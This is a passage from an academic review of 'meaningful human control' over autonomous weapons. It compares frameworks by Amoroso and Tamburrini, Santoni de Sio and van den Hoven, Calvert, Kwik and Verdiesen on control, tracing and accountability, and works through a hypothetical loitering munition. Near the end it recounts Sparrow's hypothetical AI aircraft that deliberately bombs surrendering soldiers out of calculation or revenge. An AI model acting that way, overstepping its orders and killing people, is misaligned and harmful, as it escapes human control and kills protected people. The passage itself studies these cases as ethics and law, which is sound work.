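The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini hold that a person must be a "fail-safe actor", an "accountability attractor" and a "moral agency enactor", according to the summary by Calvert (2025) in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Each role comes from a different worry about autonomous weapons and calls for a different kind of control.

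The fail-safe role comes from IHL's protection of civilians. Machines make mistakes that a person would easily notice. For example, testers have got image classifiers to mistake a school bus for an ostrich. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers might still make one that no soldier would. To catch such mistakes, the person needs up-to-date information about the target area, time to think and a working abort command.

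Accountability bears on control because international criminal law normally requires proof of a mental element. If a munition does something that nobody could have predicted, the commander can truthfully say so, and the engineers and the officials who reviewed it can say that it couldn't be tested on every possible battlefield. A court might then find that an attack looked like a war crime but that nobody can be convicted. Control must be close enough to prevent this, which means the commander must know enough about how the munition will behave, in that area and during that time, for the attack to be the commander's own act. A smaller search area and a shorter time limit might give the commander that knowledge, whereas an abort button doesn't.

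The third role is about human dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that a decision to take a life must come from a moral agent, which a machine is not. This requires a person to make the decision, not just have the power to reverse a machine's decision.

A person can fill some of these roles but not others. The supervisor of a ship's missile defences can switch them off but might never decide to fire at a particular missile. A commander who launches a salvo at an identified line of tanks can't call it back and is therefore no longer a fail-safe, but plainly made the decision and is responsible for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to fill all three roles in every case, but they don't think this requires the same amount of control for every weapon.

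Amoroso and Tamburrini use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program picks a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a person stops it, and at the fifth, it attacks without any human involvement after activation. They would require one of the first two levels by default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. For example, the fourth level might be enough for a system that only defends against incoming missiles. They reject the fifth level unless the area and time are so narrow that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person, which would rule out a munition that searches a road for an hour.

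On this view, any arrangement for human control must make accountability possible. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether the operator had enough information to act lawfully. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also ask whether a court could justly convict someone if the weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. If no one could be justly convicted, human control over the weapon isn't meaningful, however well the weapon performs in trials.

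For Amoroso and Tamburrini, a person can fill the role of "attractor" only if the conditions for criminal responsibility are met, including knowledge. The word is unfortunate because it suggests someone stationed near the weapon to draw the blame. The operator in Trabucco's Reaper scenario would fit that description, but fifteen seconds and a prompt on a screen would probably not give the operator the required knowledge.

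Trabucco could accept the fail-safe role as control and treat the other two as separate requirements, as McFarland suggests for dignity. The best reason for designers to consider all three roles together is that a change made for one can damage another, but this doesn't show that all three are forms of control. For example, giving an operator a veto adds a fail-safe, but it may also let the commander blame the operator for not using the veto, while the operator blames the commander for ordering the attack.

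### Tracking and tracing

The most developed account comes from two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of when people are morally responsible for their everyday actions. The theory is compatibilist, which means that a person can be responsible for an action even if prior causes fully explain it. Responsibility depends on the kind of process that produced the action.

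According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person who is responsible for an action has "guidance control" over it, which has two conditions. One is that the process behind the action is moderately responsive to reasons. This means that a person acting through that process would, in a wide enough range of circumstances, recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic person who sees somebody outside in need of help, and knows that helping would be right, may be unable to leave the house because of the phobia.

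The other condition is that the process is the person's own. A brainwashed person might respond to reasons very well, but the process belongs in a sense to whoever did the brainwashing. To make a process their own, people must see that their decisions have effects in the world and that others may react morally to them because of those effects. They must also base these beliefs appropriately on their evidence. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin, and can't blame the result on it.

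Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition, and they hold that meaningful human control requires both.

Tracking requires the system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and equipment separate the human from the effects. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target, and let M be the sensors and software that the commander relies on to find out. M tracks P if two things hold:

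- If P were false, M would not report P.
- If P were true, M would report P.

These conditions concern what M would do if the facts were different, so a record of correct answers isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A munition that recognised troop transports by the dust around them would have the same defect.

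A weapon has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the relevant people's moral reasons came to call for a different action, the weapon's behaviour would have to change too. These people may be operators, designers, programmers, policy-makers or legislators.

Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use might have.
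- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have "legitimate moral reactions" to them because of their role and the system's effects.

These can be called knowledge of the weapon and awareness of being answerable for it. The idea of tracing is common in theories of responsibility, and the usual example is a drunk driver. The driver may be incapable of good judgement at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases where several people are connected through a machine. For example, an airline pilot may have to leave a split-second manoeuvre to an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot must find out beforehand whether the system will allow the right action in an emergency, and the designers must make that check possible.

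### A munition that works well and a commander who doesn't know why

A weapon can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Suppose that the munition on the road reliably attacks troop transports and spares civilian vehicles, even at night and in heavy rain, and recognises when a bus has gone back into ordinary service. Tests show that it would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. Its behaviour also follows the reasons of the people who wrote its rules, so if they decided to spare another kind of vehicle, it would spare that too. It therefore satisfies tracking for operations on this road.

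The engineers know that the munition works only on open roads and becomes unreliable where vehicles stand close together. The defence ministry never tells them where the army uses it and has assured them that its use is entirely the army's business, so they have no reason to expect anyone to blame them for a strike. The commander expects to answer for the strike, but has had one afternoon of training and can't see the test reports because the ministry has classified them. Tracing fails because nobody both knows the munition's limits and expects to answer for its use.

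People can lack meaningful control over a weapon even when it hits a lawful target and harms no civilians. Here the good result depended on the road being open, and nobody who knew this was in a position to act on it. If the enemy column drives into a market town tomorrow, the commander will launch the next munition just as confidently, and the engineers will never hear about it. Someone who satisfied the tracing condition could keep the munition out of the town, which is control in the ordinary causal sense.

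Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case. Their programmers know the machine's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that role but overestimate the machine because they lack training or experience. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that tracing fails, leaving a responsibility gap. This conclusion applies a stricter test than their own definition, which requires only that somebody be "in a position to understand". A programmer who could easily have realised that others would blame the makers, but never thought about it, seems to meet this definition. The lenient wording is easier for an inspector to apply, but a person who could have understood and did not is unlikely to prevent anything.

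Tracing also requires more of an army than naming a responsible officer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Mark Roorda's proposal that commanders have enough control if they properly follow existing NATO targeting procedures, even if no human takes part in the attack itself. They agree that control doesn't require someone to be close to the attack in space or time, but they doubt that commanders can do everything such procedures would require. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider, including the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with IHL in that particular place, the staff's capacity to deactivate it at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A general who is told to assess all this may be unable to. The colonel who signs for an unpredictable weapon therefore contributes nothing to tracing.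 This makes the account less vulnerable than a bare list to the worry that armies will accept a name in place of a safe weapon.

Tracing also avoids Trabucco's objection that responsibility becomes relevant only after an attack. It depends on whether people understand the weapon and know that they are answerable for its use. An inspector could find this out by interviewing the commander and the engineers before an attack, even if nobody ever investigates the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing is meant to ensure that there are always people "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes, and not only to find someone to blame.

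Trabucco could still reply that the capability comes from knowledge, and attackers already have a legal duty to inform themselves. Accountability enters through the other requirement, that people be aware they are answerable. That awareness can affect an attack only if people who expect to be blamed take more care. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show that it comes early enough to influence an attack, but they leave open how much it does. They cite arguments that reliance on computers weakens people's sense of responsibility, without testing whether a stronger sense of responsibility leads to safer attacks.

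Awareness of others' moral reactions is also less than full accountability, because a commander can expect such reactions from colleagues, the public or the victims' families even in an army that has no investigators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this by treating a suitable system of social and legal rules as necessary for meaningful control, since such rules help determine who may fairly be held responsible. But their definition doesn't require the system to include a log, an inquiry or a court.

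### Does "control" now mean "fit to be blamed for"?

It is odd to define control through a theory of responsibility. An engineer who asks whether a weapon is under control usually wants to know whether it will do what people intend, but tracing is partly about whether there is someone others could fairly blame. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the term "meaningful human control" as meant to specify the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps. But if a weapon is under meaningful control only when someone can be responsible for what it does, the claim that meaningful control prevents responsibility gaps is true by definition and gives us no information about weapons.

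One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases seems to support this objection. A commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of armed conflict, and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this attack satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions. It is easy to accept that it satisfies tracing, because the commander understands the weapon and is plainly culpable. It is harder to accept that it satisfies tracking, because the weapon doesn't respond to many important moral reasons. They reply that it responds to the reasons of the person who deployed it, although those reasons are wrong. This avoids equating "controlled" with "good", and they say that meaningful control isn't sufficient for morally acceptable behaviour. Yet it is hard to see why the commander's bad reasons are the "relevant" moral ones, unless it is because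 the commander is the person to blame.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's defence rests on the word "meaningful". They say that a person acting under the influence of a drug or a phobia still has causal control over the action but lacks the kind of control that grounds responsibility. They call this second kind "meaningful human control". An engineer can still ask whether the weapon obeys its settings, and can answer without redefining "control".

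People can apply most of the definition without first deciding who is to blame. Inspectors can test whether a munition distinguishes a bus from a troop transport, and can question a commander about the munition's limits. Only the phrase "legitimate moral reactions" risks circularity, because whether it is legitimate to blame the commander seems to depend on whether the commander was in control, which the definition is supposed to settle. Looking at people's roles avoids this problem. If an army has made a commander responsible for choosing the search area and provided the means to choose it well, others may legitimately react to a careless choice. This can be established before anyone decides whether the whole system is under meaningful control.

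So the objection shows that nobody can use the definition as evidence that controlled weapons leave no responsibility gaps, because that is true by definition. The definition is still useful for finding out what is wrong with a particular weapon and the people around it, as it was with the munition on the road.

### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their conditions to guide design. They argued that designers can improve tracking by changing either the machine or its surroundings. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists may be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists can't enter. The equivalent for a munition would be to confine it to places where it won't encounter things it can't recognise. To improve tracing, they argued, institutions have to train and license people, and check whether they are able and motivated in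 practice to do their part.

Calvert, a transport researcher also at Delft, has developed this into a general framework for autonomous systems. The machine and its user are at the centre, designers, manufacturers and trainers are around them, and regulators, government and society are further out. Calvert calls people close to the operation "proximal" and those further away "distal". A designer who will never see the machine in use can therefore be part of the chain of control, much as in Trabucco's account of a weapon's life cycle.

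To apply tracing, an organisation maps the chain of control from each of these people to the machine. It then assesses whether each person has the knowledge and ability to control it, which training, certification or licensing can confirm. It also decides what backup is needed if someone fails. Calvert wants organisations to use the framework to design new systems and evaluate existing ones, and then to correct any problems they find. Designers or regulators might change the software or the training, while users improve through experience. For the munition on the road, the mapping should show that the engineers' knowledge never reaches the commander. The ministry could then release the test reports, extend the training or forbid launches near towns.

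Tracking is harder to turn into a procedure. Calvert writes that designers must identify the relevant human reasons for each system and validate its behaviour against them, but leaves the technical work of doing so outside the framework. For a weapon, that work is much of the difficulty. Although a ministry can keep a register of who has completed a course, it cannot use a register to establish whether a classifier would still recognise a bus in untested conditions.

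Calvert also reports that work on weapons has stalled, while researchers studying automated driving have made more progress. They have developed a method that scores how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated vehicle can exert over it.

A framework this inclusive risks counting every human contribution as control. The engineer Mary Cummings has argued that meaningful human control isn't enough for autonomous weapons, because people make mistakes that machines avoid, and that certification should determine which tasks a machine may take over. Calvert replies that certification is itself a human role and so fits within tracing. That is reasonable for an official who can refuse to approve a weapon, but if any human role counts as control, the definition no longer excludes anything.

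Calvert changes tracing in two ways that matter for accountability. First, Calvert requires people with "the ability to act". The 2018 definition requires somebody who understands the system, but doesn't explicitly require that person to have any power over it, so a retired designer who knew the munition perfectly and accepted blame for it might meet that definition. Calvert's requirement would exclude the designer, and it brings tracing closer to control in the causal sense. Second, Calvert puts less emphasis on people understanding their exposure to moral consequences. Calvert keeps this requirement but notes that it isn't the paper's main focus, and the practical steps concentrate on knowledge, ability and the chain of control. An army could carry out those steps, training and certifying everyone from the programmers to the commander, without telling any of them who would question them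 if the munition hit a bus.

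## Accountability as the result of control and as feedback into it

Trabucco treats accountability as separate from control, while Article 36 treats it as part of control. A middle position treats accountability as a result of good control. If a commander understands a munition, chooses it knowingly and limits where it can go, somebody can fairly answer for what it does. What an army learns from that person's account can then shape its next attack. Horowitz and Scharre linked informed operators to accountable ones with only the word "therefore". Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, tried to supply the missing steps in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

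### How Kwik built his framework

Kwik suspected that people disagreed about meaningful human control less than their lists of requirements suggested. He collected statements that governments, international organisations, NGOs and individual authors had made between 2013 and 2021. A statement qualified if it claimed that some condition contributes to meaningful human control or is necessary for it. He gave every statement equal weight, whoever had made it. He then sorted the conditions into categories, merging and splitting them until he had five:

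- awareness, meaning what the deployer knows about the weapon and its surroundings
- weaponeering, the military term for choosing a weapon to produce a particular effect on a target
- context control, meaning the limits the deployer puts on the weapon and the operation
- predictability
- accountability

He also searched the statements for claims about how one condition affects another, looking for phrases such as "provides" and "is a function of". He used these claims to put the conditions in order. For example, commanders can't sensibly choose a munition before they know what it does, and they can't predict its effects before deciding where to send it. The resulting sequence follows the cycle armed forces already use to plan attacks.

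Kwik's method looks for what the sources share, so it is a poor way to find out whether accountability belongs on the list. In a trial run with three lists, accountability appeared in Article 36's and the ICRC's but not in that of the lawyer Thilo Marauhn, who reduces control to knowledge and will. Kwik set the omission aside because he was looking for common ground. Accountability is therefore one of the five because many people had asked for it. One of the journal's reviewers, in comments published with *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, complained that the paper's only novelty was the synthesis. But Kwik does add his own argument that accountability differs in kind from most of the list.

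### Elements that are really goals

He took the idea from Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency that compared definitions from states and civil society. Musco Eklund noticed that predictability seemed to be a "goal-element", something the other elements help achieve. Limiting the area of an operation makes a munition more predictable, and so does understanding the munition or the terrain. A commander who has done all of that doesn't need to take a separate step to achieve predictability.

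Musco Eklund left questions of accountability largely aside, and suggested that some organisations list it because they worry that nobody will be responsible for unlawful acts. Kwik extended her label to accountability, arguing that, "as long as we require it to be just", it results from earlier steps that make it fair to blame someone. The condition about justice is essential because a state could have accountability without any of those steps if it declared deployers liable for whatever their munitions do, regardless of what they knew. Kwik mentioned this option and noted that many people consider it unfair.

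Predictability and accountability are less alike as goals than their shared label suggests. Commanders want predictability because they need it to hit the right target and to judge whether an attack is lawful. They don't shorten a time limit to make themselves easier to prosecute. Accountability is a goal for the people who regulate commanders, so someone other than the commander may have to pursue it.

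### One deployment, step by step

Kwik focuses on the deployer and traces the deployer's thinking from the first briefing to the aftermath of the attack. The earlier example of the commander with the loitering munition applies here too, this time starting before the launch.

The commander first learns from test reports that the classifier mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for troop transports. Reconnaissance shows that about forty civilian vehicles an hour use the road by day but only three an hour after midnight, when most of the convoys move. The staff also have to consider how the munition will react to this road and to an enemy who may put out decoys or carry soldiers in buses. Kwik counts foreseeable countermeasures as part of awareness because IHL requires attackers to take account of those that could affect civilians.

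Next the commander decides whether to use the munition at all. Kwik regards this decision as the most powerful form of control anyone has over a weapon. He quotes Jeroen van den Boogaard and Mark Roorda, who call it "the ultimate failsafe", because a commander who can't work out what a weapon might do can always leave it behind. If the road ran through a crowded town, leaving the munition behind would be the right decision.

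After choosing the munition, the commander sets limits on its use. Some are software settings. The commander might switch off the software's ability to keep learning in the field, because learning could improve its performance but would make it harder to predict. Other limits concern the operation, such as restricting the search to one hour after midnight or setting up a roadblock to keep civilian traffic away. Strict limits can partly make up for a poor understanding of the system, and Roorda expects commanders to restrict a system more when they find it hard to understand.

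Kwik also includes a live link to a human supervisor as a possible limit, with the caveat that some of his sources insist a person must take part in real time, while others deny that the law requires it. The munition in this example has no such link.

The commander can now estimate the chance that the munition dives on a civilian vehicle. If the classifier's mistakes are independent and no troop transport appears first, the chance during an hour of daytime traffic is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. After midnight, without a roadblock, it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent. The commander launches after midnight, and forty minutes later the munition hits a bus.

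People who argue for a responsibility gap assume that the engineers have the knowledge that blame requires, while the commander has only the causal role. Kwik replies that the earlier steps give the commander both. Awareness and prediction supply knowledge from which a court might infer a mental element. This commander had read the test reports and estimated the risk, so ignorance is no excuse. The choice of weapon and the limits on its use supply the causal act. The commander chose the munition, the road and the hour, and those choices led to the strike even though nobody chose the bus as a target.

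*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon meets the control condition for blame even if the weapon kills the wrong person, because nothing would have happened if nobody had pressed the button. The same is true of a soldier who presses a button without knowing what it launches. Kwik's account is stronger because it also covers what the person knew.

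### Does accountability "follow naturally"?

Kwik writes that accountability "follows naturally" once a deployer has properly carried out the earlier steps. Yet he also says that choosing the weapon and limiting its use are the wrongful acts that cause a violation. If the deployer did both properly, it is hard to see how either was wrongful.

The claim works best for a commander who does the research and then ignores it. Someone who knew about the 55 per cent risk and launched at noon anyway, with no pressing reason, understood the danger and chose badly. The commander who waited until after midnight knew just as much but may have made a defensible choice, and can cite the notes on traffic and error rates in defence. Knowledge and causation make it reasonable to question someone, but they don't establish that the person did anything wrong.

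The careful commander would still have to explain the attack, but an inquiry could accept the explanation, and then nobody would be to blame for the deaths of the bus passengers. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would make states responsible for harm from autonomous weapons because no individual may have had the necessary intent. If states adopted it, they would be accountable for the harm because of a legal rule, not because of the commander's control.

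A commander has to explain an attack only if somebody asks. *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2020) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability needs a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or a superior officer, that can question people about their conduct and judge it. Kwik's steps produce a person who is fit to be questioned, but they don't create a forum, so a commander in an army that never investigates could follow every step and never have to account for anything.

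An inquiry also needs evidence. The munition destroyed itself and any data stored only on board. If nobody kept the traffic count, the settings or the version of the test report that the commander saw, a careful commander could not prove having taken care, and a reckless one could plead ignorance. Awareness removes that excuse only if someone can prove it. Delay makes this harder. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that the time between authorising an autonomous attack and its execution can let a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system specifically did.

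There are several proposals for better records:

- *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns swarms of robots in disaster response, recommends logging what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself. For the bus, that would mean keeping the traffic count and the test report along with the launch order.
- ICRAC (2018), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, calls for a tamper-proof system that can confirm after an attack that a human being directly controlled it. ICRAC wants this for verifying a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because inspectors can't realistically prove that software has no autonomous mode.
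- *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", through which people would authorise a system's actions beforehand and accept responsibility for them.

Each of these is extra work that a deployer could skip and still understand, choose and limit a weapon well. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* reflects this by scoring how well people can audit a system separately from how well they can understand and predict it.

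The commander's information may also be wrong. If the classifier's true error rate were 10 per cent, the risk after midnight would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent instead of 6. The commander would have followed every step while relying on a bad test report, and whoever wrote or approved that report might be the one who should answer. Kwik acknowledges that much of a deployer's control depends on earlier decisions about design and procurement, but he confines his framework to operations. The framework is more useful for judging when a deployer is answerable than for identifying who is answerable instead.

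An admiring reviewer raised a related doubt, that Kwik might underestimate how opaque AI systems are. If even the engineers can't explain why a classifier matched the bus, a commander can hardly be expected to foresee the match. Kwik answers that commanders must not use a weapon they don't adequately understand. He and Tom van Engers have argued that a lack of transparency can by itself rule out lawful use. Others can therefore hold a commander accountable for using an opaque weapon, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Kwik leaves the question of how much understanding is adequate for later work.

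A person supervising a weapon may not really be in control of it. Kwik himself lists reasons for this, among them poor training, automation bias and too little information about the surroundings. He therefore goes too far when he suggests, in a note, that supervised weapons generally pose no accountability problem because the operator makes and causes the final decision. The Reaper operator in Trabucco's scenario had a live link and fifteen seconds to decide. By Kwik's own standard, the link alone shouldn't make that operator accountable for the six deaths.

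### What an army can learn from an attack

In Kwik's diagram of the sequence, accountability is a side branch for cases in which someone may have broken the law, while the main line continues to what he calls "assessment awareness", the information that comes back after an attack. Armed forces already check whether they hit the intended target and what went wrong, and they use the results in planning. Kwik's sources on human control rarely mentioned this step, but he added it because any sound decision process includes such a step and because it connects the end of one attack to the beginning of the next.

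Van den Boogaard and Roorda, as quoted by Kwik, write that people can exercise control "after use" if they can work out why a weapon malfunctioned or had undesired results, and act to prevent a repetition. The action may be technical, such as correcting the classifier, or it may be holding someone to account.

Accountability for one attack can contribute to control over later ones. An army usually has more munitions of the same type, and a correction made after Monday's attack can change Tuesday's search area or the software itself. A single munition cannot be controlled after it has been used, so accountability comes too late for the attack in question, as Trabucco argues.

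For example, investigators might trace the strike to a lack of night-time images in the training data, and engineers might then add some. Even if only the engineers' decision counts as control, they made it because of what the investigation found.

Learning from attacks is hard because one bad result proves very little. If the forecast risk of hitting a civilian vehicle is 6 per cent, the munition should hit one about once in every seventeen launches even if the forecast is exactly right. Over twenty such launches, an army should expect about one mistaken strike. Five would put the forecast in serious doubt, since that many would happen by chance only about once in 200 series of twenty. But perhaps no commander has launched more than three, so the institution has to gather the records from all of them and compare the results with the forecasts.

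Much of this can happen without anyone being accountable. Technicians could count the strikes, find the flaw and correct the classifier without asking any officer to justify a decision. Accountability adds most when the fault lies in someone's judgement. A log can show that the road stayed open to civilian traffic, but only the commander can explain why there was no roadblock. A forum can also require a change that a unit would rather avoid. But officers who fear punishment may write less candid reports, and the army would then learn less. Evidence about real investigations is needed to determine which effect is stronger.

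### Where the loop breaks

The framework that Verdiesen and two colleagues published online in 2020 covers the institutions that Kwik's later framework leaves out. Santoni de Sio, one of the three, had earlier helped develop the tracking and tracing conditions. They wrote the new framework because they think accounts of meaningful human control, including work that builds on those conditions, contain too little about the bodies that must oversee weapons and call people to account.

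Following Bovens, Verdiesen and colleagues treat accountability as one form of control among several. Orders and regulations also control people, but they don't require people to explain themselves to a forum, as accountability does. Accountability is control after the event. A superior who has delegated a task uses it to find out whether the subordinate stayed within the mandate. This is an institution's control over its people, so it doesn't conflict with Kwik's view that accountability results from a deployer's control over a weapon.

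The framework is a grid with three layers and three stages. The technical layer contains the weapon itself, with its inputs and outputs. The socio-technical layer contains the people who work with it, and the governance layer contains the institutions that supervise them. Each layer needs some form of control before, during and after the weapon's use. To test the grid, Verdiesen and colleagues filled it with instruments that the Dutch armed forces already used for conventional weapons:

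| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | The military's targeting process | Evaluation for parliament, and sometimes a second review five years later |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement and other limits on the operation | Forward air controller, who controls the release of weapons | Report on each use of a weapon, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
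| Technical | Setting that determines how tightly a weapon is held | Feedback loop in some guided missiles, but none in most weapons | Assessment of the damage |

Accountability can fail in any of the three layers. If nobody can retrieve information about what the machine decided, the operator can't give a meaningful account of it. The same is true if the information exists but the operator lacks the training to interpret it. And if no institution presses people for an explanation, those who could give one may never have to. In the case of the bus, the missing records are a failure of the technical layer, and the missing investigation is a failure of the governance layer. Kwik's awareness step mainly protects against failure in the socio-technical layer by making sure the deployer understands the weapon.

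Autonomous weapons cause the most difficulty in the middle column. People set the goal, but the weapon selects how to reach it, so nobody in the socio-technical layer controls its particular actions during the attack. To some extent this is what "autonomous" means, and Kwik would rely on limits set beforehand to compensate. In the governance layer, the military runs the targeting process itself, and no independent institution monitors what an autonomous weapon does while it is in use. Verdiesen and colleagues argue that this weakens accountability afterwards, because nobody outside the armed forces can confirm that the attack happened as reported. An inquiry into the bus would have to rely on the army's account.

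They suggest an independent monitoring process as one remedy but leave its design to future research. Such monitoring would be difficult in the middle of a battle. A tamper-proof log of the kind ICRAC wants might provide some of it, since an outside body could read the log afterwards without having been present.

The grid also shows the stages a lesson must pass through. The damage assessment goes into the report on the attack, which should inform the review of the whole mission. Within the armed forces, information also goes back to the people planning the next operation, and findings from individual attacks can lead to new rules of engagement. At the governance level, Verdiesen and colleagues found that the feedback loop often stays open. The Netherlands reviews its own missions, but the UN or NATO writes the mandates, and it is hard to get one country's conclusions into a document that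 many countries have to agree on. If the review of the bus strike stops at parliament in The Hague, the next mandate will be written without it.

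## Whether control and accountability can exist without each other

Two requirements are distinct if either can be met without the other. The four cases below apply this test to a munition that searches a road for troop transports. "Control" has its plain causal sense here.

| | Somebody must answer for the attack | Nobody has to answer for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| People control the munition | A commander who knows the munition's error rate limits it to one hour after midnight. It hits a troop transport. The army has logged the settings, and an inquiry can make the commander explain them. | A crew with the same knowledge and the same settings makes the same precise strike. Its government has made it immune from every inquiry, court and disciplinary board. |
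| Nobody controls what the munition attacks | The munition rewrites its own software in flight, and no one can predict its targets. A general who has no part in launching it has agreed in advance to take the punishment for whatever it does. | A militia launches the same unpredictable munition. It keeps no records and answers to no court or superior. |

The commander and the immune crew know the same things, choose the same settings and get the same result. If the commander had control over the strike, so did the crew. The crew lacks only somebody to answer to. Article 36 could reply that the crew's control therefore isn't meaningful, because accountability is on its list of requirements, but this would only restate that the crew isn't accountable. The crew might also satisfy the tracing condition, since its members can understand the munition and know that other people would blame them for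 a massacre.

The general's promise doesn't make the munition any easier to predict. People on the road are in as much danger from it as they would be from the militia's. Yet the general, unlike the militia, can go to prison for what the munition does.

So control and accountability can each exist without the other. In the general's case, though, it seems unfair to punish someone for an attack in which they took no part. Much of the philosophical debate about autonomous weapons is over whether accountability without control can ever be fair.

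### Why blame seems to need control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which gave the problem its name, starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control. Having control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With most machines, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual how the machine will behave. For a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that burned normally is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is responsible.

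Sometimes nobody is to blame when a machine fails. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. He then gives the vehicle software that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch seemed, and uses these records to choose a route. The vehicle falls into a hole again, but this time the technician gave no steering command. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly written, and that the software based its choice on pictures it took after landing.

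According to Matthias, programmers lose control by degrees. Someone who writes conventional code can inspect every line of it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. If it keeps learning in use, it changes after the tests, and its makers have to permit some errors because it learns by trial and error. A machine that works far away can also fail before its makers find out. Matthias's examples include the targeting systems of military missiles. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machines to be responsible for what they do. He doesn't think society can give these machines up, so he wants moral and legal ways of dealing with this gap in responsibility.

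Matthias's argument works best for machines that keep learning in use. A commander who switches off a munition's learning before launch removes one source of surprise, though it may still be impossible to tell how the classifier reaches its decisions. Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge too quickly. He says in a footnote that a manufacturer might know that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, but that this doesn't help with responsibility because it doesn't guarantee against errors. Hardly anyone who drives a car or builds a bridge has such a guarantee. A commander who knows that a classifier mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for troop transports has information directly relevant to whether to launch. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, which is a form of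 responsibility for risk.

### Programmer, commander and machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a harsher conclusion about weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), which is unrelated to Article 36's paper of the same name, he imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI. It deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted revenge for robots that the enemy had destroyed. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime.

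Sparrow believes a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody will accept responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. He therefore looks for someone to blame for the bombing.

Blaming the programmers would be fair only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk by using it. And the more the machine learns from its own experience, the less the programmers determine its decisions. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after growing up and leaving home.

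Armies prefer to put responsibility on the commanding officer, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells may miss. Sparrow does not object to this when a weapon is merely inaccurate. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, the officer's orders influence but do not determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the machine's decisions.

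Sparrow argues that the machine itself can be responsible only if people can punish it, and that punishment must make it suffer in a way that would move us as human suffering does. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to war instead of a soldier would bring no moral gain.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. An army that uses the weapons must either hold no one accountable for some deaths or punish officers for things they couldn't control. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical.

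This argument largely doesn't apply to the munition on the road, because Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument about more advanced machines depends on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But when someone hires a murderer, both are responsible for the death. The officer therefore can't escape blame just because the machine made its own decision. A better defence would be that nobody could have foreseen the massacre.

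### When nobody is to blame

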